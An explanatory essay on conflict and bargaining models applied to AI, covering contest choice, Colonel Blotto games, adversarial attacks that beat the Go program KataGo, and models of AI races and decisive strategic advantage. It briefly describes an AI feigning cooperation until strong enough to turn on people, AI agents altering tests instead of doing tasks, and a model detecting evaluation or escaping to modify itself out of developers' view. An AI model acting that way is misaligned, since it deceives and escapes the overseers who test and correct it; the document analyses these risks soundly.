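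In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He argues that both main causes of bargaining failure would be especially serious between them. Humans have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and interpreting how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. An AI's capabilities could also jump suddenly, which makes it harder for either side to trust the other's promises. Humans and AIs may also lack shared conventions for limiting a conflict once it starts.

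Goldstein's remedies follow from this diagnosis. Better measurement would reduce disagreement about who would win, and capping capability improvements would reduce the shift in power. He also suggests designing AI systems to be more like humans and letting them take part in democratic institutions, so they have a peaceful way to pursue their interests.

### When the stronger side can eliminate the weaker

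A bargain lasts only if the stronger side would lose something by breaking it. If A were certain to win but would lose 0.02 by fighting, it would accept nothing less than 0.98, and B could keep at most 0.02. If A could eliminate B without any loss, the bargaining range would shrink to a single point where A has everything. An AI or a country in that position might sign an agreement but, within the model, would have no reason to honour it.

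Fearon illustrates a similar problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their promises because breaking them can be punished later. Repetition doesn't help here because the gunslinger who is shot can't retaliate. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, make the related point that a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it, since a target that expects punishment either way gains nothing by conceding.

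The weaker side may therefore fight at very poor odds if it expects such a gap. A 10% chance of winning a war that destroys half the prize is worth only 5% of the prize's original value, but that is better than getting nothing.

The objection has less force if the stronger side would suffer heavy losses in eliminating the weaker side, might fail to do so, or benefits from its survival. If trade with B is worth 0.1 to A, A has as much reason to leave B alone as if it would lose 0.1 by eliminating B. Outside powers might also punish a betrayal. Otherwise, the weaker side needs limits on its rival's power that the rival can't later remove, and it has to obtain them while it can still inflict heavy losses in a war.

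## When one side can choose the contest

Lanchester's laws, the salvo equations, contest success functions and Elo ratings all take the contest as given and calculate each side's chance of winning it. Real rivals also choose when, where and how to compete, and a side that would lose one kind of contest may win another.

Some writers on AI risk think this makes a lead in intelligence worth more than those formulas imply. Their argument has three premises:

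1. The standard models give the chance of winning one particular contest.
2. The same two sides have very different chances in different contests.
3. A more capable side is better at finding contests that favour it and at drawing its rival into them.

If all three hold, the odds in a typical contest understate the more capable side's chances.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a well-known version of the argument, which concerns timing. In its "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates with people while it is weak and turns on them only once it is strong enough to win. titotal argued from chess that resources can defeat intelligence, but conceded that outside chess, a much wider choice of strategies would help the more intelligent side. The conquistador Pizarro, for example, captured the Inca ruler by ambush in a town square instead of attacking the army camped outside.

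The second premise has good support. At Omdurman, Kitchener's officers won easily by day but had feared a night attack by the same enemy. A side can also benefit from choosing the contest without being stronger overall. An AI that could break all common encryption but was mediocre at everything else would do best in conflicts that depended on secrets.

Evidence for the third premise is mixed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes game-playing programs that discovered strategies no human expert had considered, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Those programs found new moves within fixed rules, which is easier than finding a new contest. AI agents have also sometimes altered a test instead of doing the assigned task.

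### What the choice is worth

Suppose two sides could compete in any of five contests, and the side that is stronger on average has a 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% or 75% chance of winning, depending on the contest. If the contest is chosen at random, the stronger side wins 55% of the time. If the stronger side chooses, it wins 75% of the time. If the weaker side chooses, the stronger side wins only 35% of the time, so the weaker side becomes the clear favourite. If they take turns ruling out the contest they like least, the 55% contest is left.

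No contest takes place if either side can refuse to compete and keep half the prize. The stronger side refuses the two contests where its chance of winning is only 35% or 45%, and its rival refuses the other three. But an invasion or a cyberattack, unlike a chess match, doesn't need both sides' consent, so the weaker side often can't refuse when the stakes are highest.

The value of choosing the contest depends on how much the odds vary from one contest to another. In the next table, the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning an average contest, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. The lead varies between contests along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of either 50 or 200 points. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning a typical best contest if it chooses, or a typical worst one if its rival does.

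| Contests available | Stronger side chooses, spread of 50 | Stronger side chooses, spread of 200 | Weaker side chooses, spread of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 59% | 70% | 39% |
| 10 | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| 100 | 72% | 96% | 6% |

With ten contests and the wider spread, choosing the contest raises the stronger side's chance of winning from 55% to 88%. A side with no lead would get 85% from the same choice, so choosing matters far more here than being slightly stronger. On this argument, a small lead in AI is decisive only if it also brings control over the choice.

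### Spreading the enemy thin

Game theorists study a limited version of this choice in the Colonel Blotto game. Roberson's *The Colonel Blotto game* describes two players who simultaneously divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many as possible.

Luck plays no part on any single battlefield, yet a small lead in total force brings only a small lead in battlefields won. As in the all-pay auction, each player has to be unpredictable. With at least three battlefields, and as long as the two forces aren't too unequal, the weaker side's average share is

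weaker side's force / (2 × stronger side's force)

A side with 10% more force than its rival wins about 55% of the battlefields, and one with twice the force wins 75%. These figures apply when the weaker side's force is at least 2/n of the stronger side's, where n is the number of battlefields.

Below that level, the weaker side does worse than the formula predicts and can gain by adding battlefields. Suppose it has 30 units against 100. With three battlefields, the stronger side puts 33 units on each and wins all of them. With seven, an even split would put only about 14 on each, and the weaker side could win two by sending 15 to each. The stronger side can limit its losses by varying its allocation, but the weaker side still wins 15% of the battlefields on average, and adding more than seven doesn't raise that share.

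Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, add an earlier stage in which the players can create battlefields. The weaker player does so if the gap in resources exceeds a threshold, and the stronger player never does. Roberson's solution suggests why there is a threshold. If a game starts with three battlefields, a weaker player with more than two-thirds of its rival's force gains nothing from adding more. The weaker player therefore has a reason to add battlefields to this game only when the stronger player's lead is large.

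Winning 15% of the battlefields is of little use if the war goes to whoever wins most of them. Kovenock and Roberson point out in their survey, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, that each side's behaviour depends on how the separate results combine. An attacker who needs only one way into a computer network can fail nearly everywhere and still succeed. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success.

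People play the game much as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), participants with fewer resources left a random set of battlefields empty and concentrated on the rest, while those with more sent something everywhere. When sending more to a battlefield improved the odds of winning it but didn't guarantee a win, both sides spread their resources across all the battlefields. If those odds follow the ratio form with an exponent of 1, a side with twice the resources wins two-thirds of the battlefields on average, however many there are. Adding battlefields then doesn't help the weaker side, so that tactic depends on whoever sends more to a battlefield being certain to win it.

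The size of a side's units also limits how it can divide its force. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) compares a "mosaic" force of many small units with one made of larger units. The mosaic force could exploit unevenness in its opponent's allocation, but this advantage faded as the forces grew. It lasted at every force size when the forces had several kinds of capability and the battlefields responded to them differently. Software that lets one commander direct many small drones could give a country more of this flexibility, but Grana and colleagues say their games need to be more realistic before anyone applies them to real forces.

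### Why underdogs gamble

A weaker side that can't change the contest may still be able to change how much luck matters in it. Suppose the favourite's average lead equals one standard deviation of the luck. The underdog then wins 16% of the time. If it adopts a plan that doubles the standard deviation, it wins 31% of the time. Even if the plan also makes the underdog's average deficit 50% larger, it wins 23% of the time, which is still more than the original 16%.

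The favourite wants luck to matter as little as possible. In the yardstick formula, doubling the luck halves the decisiveness exponent. If the exponent falls from 4 to 2, a side with half its rival's strength wins 20% of the time instead of 6%.

Adding luck that affects both sides equally can't raise the underdog's chance of winning above 50%, but changing the contest can. In the example of the five contests, the weaker side reached 65% by choosing one that suited it.

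The weaker side's incentive to gamble also affects AI safety. A company or country that is well behind in AI gains more than the leader does from deploying an untested system, because an ordinary result would leave it behind anyway. Whether it takes the risk depends on how bad a failure would be, which a model that includes only winning and losing leaves out.

### Strategy in unequal wars

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft tested how strategy affects wars between strong and weak sides. He divided strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which target its will to fight. Conventional attack and defence are direct. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, which includes deliberate attacks on civilians. A French Ministry of Defence (2013) reading note on his book reproduces the results for 1800 to 2003.

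| Strategies of the two sides | Conflicts | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct or both indirect | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| One direct, one indirect | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The weaker side won about 28% of all these conflicts, close to the roughly 30% that War on the Rocks gives for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It won nearly three times as often when the strategies differed as when they matched. According to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, the mismatched conflicts also lasted significantly longer. A long war helps a side that only has to survive until its opponent decides that winning isn't worth more fighting.

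The difference is large, but it comes from 14 victories in 22 conflicts. With so few cases, the weaker side's true chance of winning such conflicts could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%. Weak sides also don't choose their strategies at random. Guerrilla warfare is easier with mountains, a friendly population or a safe border, and those would help a weak army whatever strategy it chose.

Only one conflict in eight had mismatched strategies, which is surprising if the weaker side could more than double its chances of winning by choosing a different strategy. Mismatches may be rare partly because guerrilla warfare usually means leaving cities and farmland to the enemy. The stronger side can also remove a mismatch by changing its strategy partway through a war.

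Most victories of this kind leave the stronger country intact. The Viet Minh made France leave Indochina but could never have occupied Paris. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country has to succeed in every contest its rivals might turn to, including long resistance. A rival that only wants to avoid domination needs to find just one contest it can keep going.

### What a single rating leaves out

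Contests can differ in who the opponent is. Suppose three players form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. The Elo formula gives all three the same rating and so predicts that every game is even.

Changing who takes part can make the ratings worse. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies of a player distort Elo ratings. If a fourth player who plays exactly like C joins the example, B gains an opponent it usually beats, and A gains one it usually loses to. If every pair plays equally often, B's rating settles about 88 points above A's. The ratings now predict that B will beat A 62% of the time, although A still wins 75% of their games.

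Elo ratings can also go wrong without a cycle, because they assume that one player's lead over a third equals their lead over a second plus the second's lead over the third. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe a case where this fails, in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 beats player 3 almost every time. If those chances are 55% and 95%, player 2 has the highest total score and therefore the highest rating. The ratings then give player 1 a 39% chance against player 2 instead of the true 55%.

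Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles mostly disappear as players improve, which would make them matter less for AI. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. The top is widest among fairly weak strategies and narrows towards perfect play, where results depend mainly on skill. They found this shape in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in real chess play by counting three-way cycles.

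The middle of the top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their proof, each strategy uses its early moves to identify itself to its opponent, then wins or deliberately loses depending on who the opponent is. The designer can therefore make any strategy beat any other. No serious player would use such strategies, so we can infer little from the cycle's length about matches between people who are trying to win.

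### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

The strongest evidence against a safe, narrow top comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an opponent only on games against a fixed copy of it. They let the opponent test how that copy would respond to any position.

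Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. They then blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs beat the attacker. Since the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats human professionals, cycles do exist near the top of Go. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

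KataGo's developers began training it on examples of the attack in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, a team that included several of the researchers behind the original attack, tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Two of the three protected KataGo against attacks used in its training, but newly trained attack programs beat all three.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move |
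|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack, to December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |

The 91% result came from a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much training compute as its target. At the exponent Jones found for Hex, a program with a twentieth of its opponent's compute would win about 2% of games. Go and Hex are different games, but the contrast shows that a general relationship between compute and strength may predict little about an opponent trained to exploit one weakness.

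Tseng and colleagues' third defence replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which compares all parts of the board directly. It also lost to ring attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had more success combining the two designs, which reduced the attack's measured success from 70% to 24%. But this test used 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and defences based on extra training had also worked against old attacks, so the improvement may not hold against new ones. KataGo moved its training to transformer networks in August 2026, which made it stronger, but Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that changing the design alone won't remove the weakness.

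A human can also choose a favourable contest without exploiting a flaw. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The head start was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus extra time for each move.

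Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose an opening that quickly settled a large part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, as Kwon (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but experts had already beaten it years earlier with the ring attack.

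Shin got most of his advantage from the rules, which he agreed to before playing. Without a head start, Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to an AI in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017. Still, Shin's opening helped him keep his lead by leaving less of the game to contest, much as a weaker army might limit the fighting by choosing a narrow pass.

### The costs of finding a better contest

All these attackers had to find their opponent's weakness first, and a side with poor information will often choose badly. In the earlier example of ten contests with a spread of 200 points, the stronger side could expect to win 88% of the time with perfect information. If its errors in judging each contest are as large as the real differences between them, the contest that looks best will typically seem to offer a 94% chance of winning but really offer about 81%. If its errors are twice as large, the apparent chance rises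 to more than 98% and the real chance falls to about 73%.

The side that chooses the contest is likely to be overconfident, because it tends to pick contests where it has overestimated its odds. More intelligence may reduce these errors, but some of the necessary facts are secret, and others become known only during the fighting.

Searching for a weakness also takes time, and the opponent can change in the meantime. Each attacker in the Go experiments trained against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A government or company would probably change its methods after a few strange losses, although the Go defences show that fixing one weakness may leave a similar one open.

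Physical limits can leave a side with only bad contests to choose from. Suppose it trails by 800 Elo points in an average contest, so its chance of winning is about 1%. If the spread is again 200 points, choosing the best of 100 contests raises that chance to about 15%, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it to about 29%. Each tenfold increase in the number of options closes less of the gap than the last. An AI confined to a few computers that people can switch off may be in this position, however many plans it considers. A clever plan can use resources more efficiently or obtain new ones, but it still needs electricity, machines and time.

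The Go experiments are also evidence that the more capable side won't always be the one that chooses the contest. The attackers were much worse at Go than KataGo, but they could practise against an exact copy of it as often as they liked. AI developers have the same advantage over their systems, since they can copy a model and test it repeatedly to look for situations in which it fails. An AI can't copy a government to practise on, though it could learn a great deal from millions of conversations with people. Developers would lose much of their advantage if a model could tell when they were testing it, or if it escaped and changed itself where they couldn't study it.

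## How models of AI races use these functions

Researchers who model AI races usually take a contest function as given and ask how much risk each competitor will accept in order to win. In an early example, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let the team with the highest score win outright, however narrow its margin. (Stuart Armstrong is not the Armstrong who studied missile salvos.)

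### The highest score wins

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

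Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could still win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The two options are equally good when

s = Δ/e

The leader can adopt at most that much safety. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 is certain to win but has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. A larger lead reduces the risk of disaster in this model but doesn't make victory more likely. With a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety.

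Better information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the chance of disaster is 52% if the teams know each other's capabilities, 50% if each knows only its own, and 25% if neither knows even its own. Ignorance, like luck, reduces how much a team gains by cutting safety. A team that knows nothing raises its chance of winning by only about seven percentage points if it cuts its safety by 0.1, whereas a team that knows it is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory.

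The danger therefore depends heavily on how steep the contest looks to the teams. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the same cut in safety is three times as likely to change the winner, and the chance of disaster when teams have no information rises from 25% to 75%.

### When a country would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sudden step with a smooth curve. Two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

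P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

This is Hirshleifer's difference form, with Δ as the capability gap. Here e is the constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The parameter σ measures uncertainty, and as it approaches zero, any lead, however small, becomes certain to win.

A racing state has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, and a pausing state has none. Racing against a paused rival gives a state an extra 0.15 of capability. The harm from losing control, C, is measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory, so a C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. "Pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to stopping, because one state still wins if both pause.

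The paper's main result is that pausing can serve a state's own interests once C exceeds a threshold that depends on σ. The table is for a leader that is ahead by 0.1. Its last column gives the C above which a state would pause even while an equally capable rival races, assuming the loser gets nothing.

| Uncertainty σ | Leader wins if both race or both pause | Leader wins if it pauses and its rival races | C needed to pause against an equal, racing rival |
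|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.7% | about 9 million |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 44% | 2.2 |

When σ is close to zero, a small lead decides the race unless the rival cuts corners. A leader that pauses alone loses almost every time, so both states race unless they value survival millions of times as much as victory. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that threshold by three-quarters. Making defeat less painful would lower it by the same amount if it shrank the gap in value between winning and losing by about two-thirds.

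Roussel and colleagues do not estimate σ. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formula can't represent that because the two states' chances of building it always add up to 1. A larger σ only brings each state's chance closer to 50%. A third outcome in which nobody succeeds, like the draws in some contest functions, would represent this uncertainty better.

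If each state is willing to pause as long as the other does, the obstacle to a pause is trust. With equal states and σ at 0.1, this is the case when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. With σ at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 2.2, and when C is above 2.2, each state pauses whatever its rival does.

### The price of a month

Two economic models from 2026 apply the same kind of curve to companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. More of this research brings forward the date when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the market by about 1.08, so a year's lead gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 against a single rival. Against two rivals who are level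 with each other, a lab with a year's lead wins 55% of the time.

The labs race faster when a month's lead is worth more. In the main scenario, they use half their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the contest is half as decisive, they use 8% and the chance falls to 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. With no reward for arriving early, the chance is 12%.

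Gan calculated the figure of 1.08 by assuming that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research and working out how much a month's lead would have to be worth to make them do so. The figure isn't based on data from past competition. It also concerns a commercial prize, and a lab can win a market without being able to defeat anyone in a war.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop. In one example, the firms' shares of a prize follow the difference form. With the paper's illustrative values, firms that always split the prize equally stop at a technology level of about 1, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If each unit of lead multiplies a firm's relative share by 2.7, the firms may continue to about 3.5, with a 78% chance of disaster by then.

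That higher limit holds only if each firm can immediately see when the other stops. A firm can then stop first and expect its rival to stop too. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens.

### A conflict made of many battles

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a political conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers and people who want no such limits. Each movement divides its strength equally among several parts, such as artists, writers and other professions, and one part from each side fights in each battle. The winner pushes the front line one step into the loser's territory. A movement with ten parts has ten steps of territory and loses when the front line has crossed all ten.

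The ratio form gives the chance of winning each battle. A randomness parameter, R, sets how much a larger part raises that chance. The decisiveness exponent is 1/R, so luck matters more when R is higher.

If both movements have the same number of parts, the formula for the whole conflict becomes very simple:

odds of winning the conflict = (odds of winning a battle)^(number of parts per side)

The exponent for the whole conflict is therefore the exponent for one battle multiplied by the number of parts on each side. If one movement is 10% stronger and R is 1, it wins 52% of battles. With ten parts on each side, it wins 72% of conflicts, and a conflict lasts about 93 battles on average. With fifty parts on each side, it wins 99% of conflicts.

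Park and Tegmark also allow for an advantage to attackers or defenders. In the ten-part example, a very strong advantage to attackers lowers the stronger side's chance of winning from 72% to 52%, because whoever wins the first battle goes on to win everything. A very strong advantage to defenders raises it to about 86%, because each side recovers easily from setbacks, so the conflict lasts longer and luck matters less.

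Their main conclusion is that people facing a sufficiently strong opponent should unite. Suppose the opponent is four times as strong but is divided into ten parts. With R at 1, a united movement wins 60% of the time, because it meets only a tenth of its opponent at once. If it splits into five parts, it wins 0.1% of the time. But if R is 10, so that luck dominates each battle, the united movement wins only 14% of the time and the five-part movement wins 23%, because a divided movement can survive several defeats while a united one is finished if it loses the first battle.

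For any value of R, unity is still best against a strong enough opponent, but how strong that opponent must be depends on R. Park and Tegmark do not estimate R for AI politics. They also assume that fighting never weakens any part, whereas in Lanchester's equations the winner also takes losses.

### How far ahead is far enough

In a less formal argument, Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a modest lead could give a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage in that case at 30% or more.

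Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, based on the industrial era, when new technology could quickly make older forces useless. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Leads of up to three years are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries.

One objection is that secrets leak. Kokotajlo replied that spying wouldn't speed up as much as research, and that the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. Another objection is that the followers could form a coalition and share their work. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If a coalition did succeed, it would become a project with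 a decisive lead.

Kokotajlo later found that the original argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake that affects whether a project can keep its lead. Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but it also lets rivals rediscover the project's secrets sooner. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, but conceded that a project producing only a small part of the world's progress would struggle to stay that far ahead. A company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research might manage it.

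Paul Christiano, whose views Kokotajlo had been disputing, agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it might instead take control of the government through AI-aided lobbying and activism.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead is enough to dominate. They think people who favour racing imagine some capability level N at which AI can dominate anyone with level N − 1. If progress is continuous, there may be no such level.

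They give several reasons why a larger lead would be hard to get. If returns to computing power and data are diminishing, the leader needs more of both to advance than followers need to catch up. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs. Military strength may depend mainly on how many weapons a country has, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast it could build them.

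The main objection to their view is that AI could start to improve itself, turning a small lead into a large one before rivals could respond. They reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That risk is a good reason not to want to be the leader, but it doesn't make a large gap less likely. They accept that better algorithms might allow rapid gains and that AI might help companies prevent theft, and they say that none of their arguments is conclusive.

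These doubts directly affect their conclusion about racing. In their illustrative payoff table, a country that races alone gets 4 if victory brings domination, and 3 if nobody races. They lower the 4 to 3 because they think domination is less likely than it seems, so a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races too, so their case against racing also depends on the claim that restraint makes a rival less likely to race.

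The two arguments may not conflict. If AI advanced by one level every two months, a country at level 30 would be two and a half years ahead of one at level 15, which is within Kokotajlo's range. If it advanced by one level a week, the same gap would be a lead of less than four months. Neither side says how long a level takes or how much stronger it makes a country.

### From a lead to fighting strength

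None of these models measures how a lead in computing power, months or test scores changes a country's effective strength in a conflict. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and GDP into a single gap, but they give it no unit, so a tenfold lead in computing power could be a gap of 0.1 or 1. With σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives the leading country a 73% chance of winning, while a gap of 1 gives it more than 99.9%.

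A lead can be measured in months, but how much it improves the odds of winning is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo claimed that a 30-year lead in the industrial era could be worth at least 400 Elo points, or odds of about 10 to 1. This claim can be compared with Gan's figure if we assume that the lead was worth exactly 400 points and that each month of lead multiplies the odds by the same amount.

| Lead over one rival | Gan's commercial contest | Kokotajlo, progress 10 times faster | Kokotajlo, progress 100 times faster |
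|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | 52% | 65% |
| 3 months | 56% | 55% | 87% |
| 12 months | 71% | 68% | over 99.9% |

The numbers in the first two columns are close only by coincidence, since one column comes from an assumption about how labs spend their computing power and the other from a guess about wars. The last two columns come from the same guess and differ only in the speed of progress.

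Other models leave readers to work out how a capability gap translates into a chance of victory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats a state's chance of winning after it breaks an agreement to limit AI as an input. This chance is near 50% if others detect the violation quickly, and may be much higher if the state can first build a substantial lead. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) qualitatively maps how computing resources and AI capabilities might contribute to national power, and leaves turning the map into a simulation as a later step.

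At least three relationships connect computing power to victory: how much it improves a country's AI, how much better AI improves its forces, and how much stronger forces raise its chance of winning. If each follows a power law, their exponents multiply. Suppose ten times the computing power makes AI 26% better, which is an exponent of 0.1. Suppose also that the decisiveness exponent for battle is 3, about what the battles between the Western Allies and Germany suggest. If forces improve in proportion to AI, an exponent of 1, ten times the computing power gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of winning. If the exponent linking AI to forces is 3 instead, the chance is 89%, and if it is 0.3, the chance is 55%.

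That middle exponent is the least understood of the three, and it probably depends on what the AI is used for. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that helps cheap drones hit their targets can matter more in war than a far more powerful general one. So a country could lead in total computing power but trail in the software that decides a particular battle. Better AI can also help both sides of the same contest. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, one model may be better at finding software vulnerabilities and another at fixing them, and these abilities needn't be measurable on the same scale.

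Experiments could measure part of the relationship. Researchers could give two otherwise equal teams different AI models in a war game or a simulated cyberattack, swap the models between teams, and count the wins. Repeating this with models trained on different amounts of computing power would give an exponent for that game. Applying the result to a real war would still require knowing how quickly each country could deploy its best model and how many weapons it had for the model to direct.
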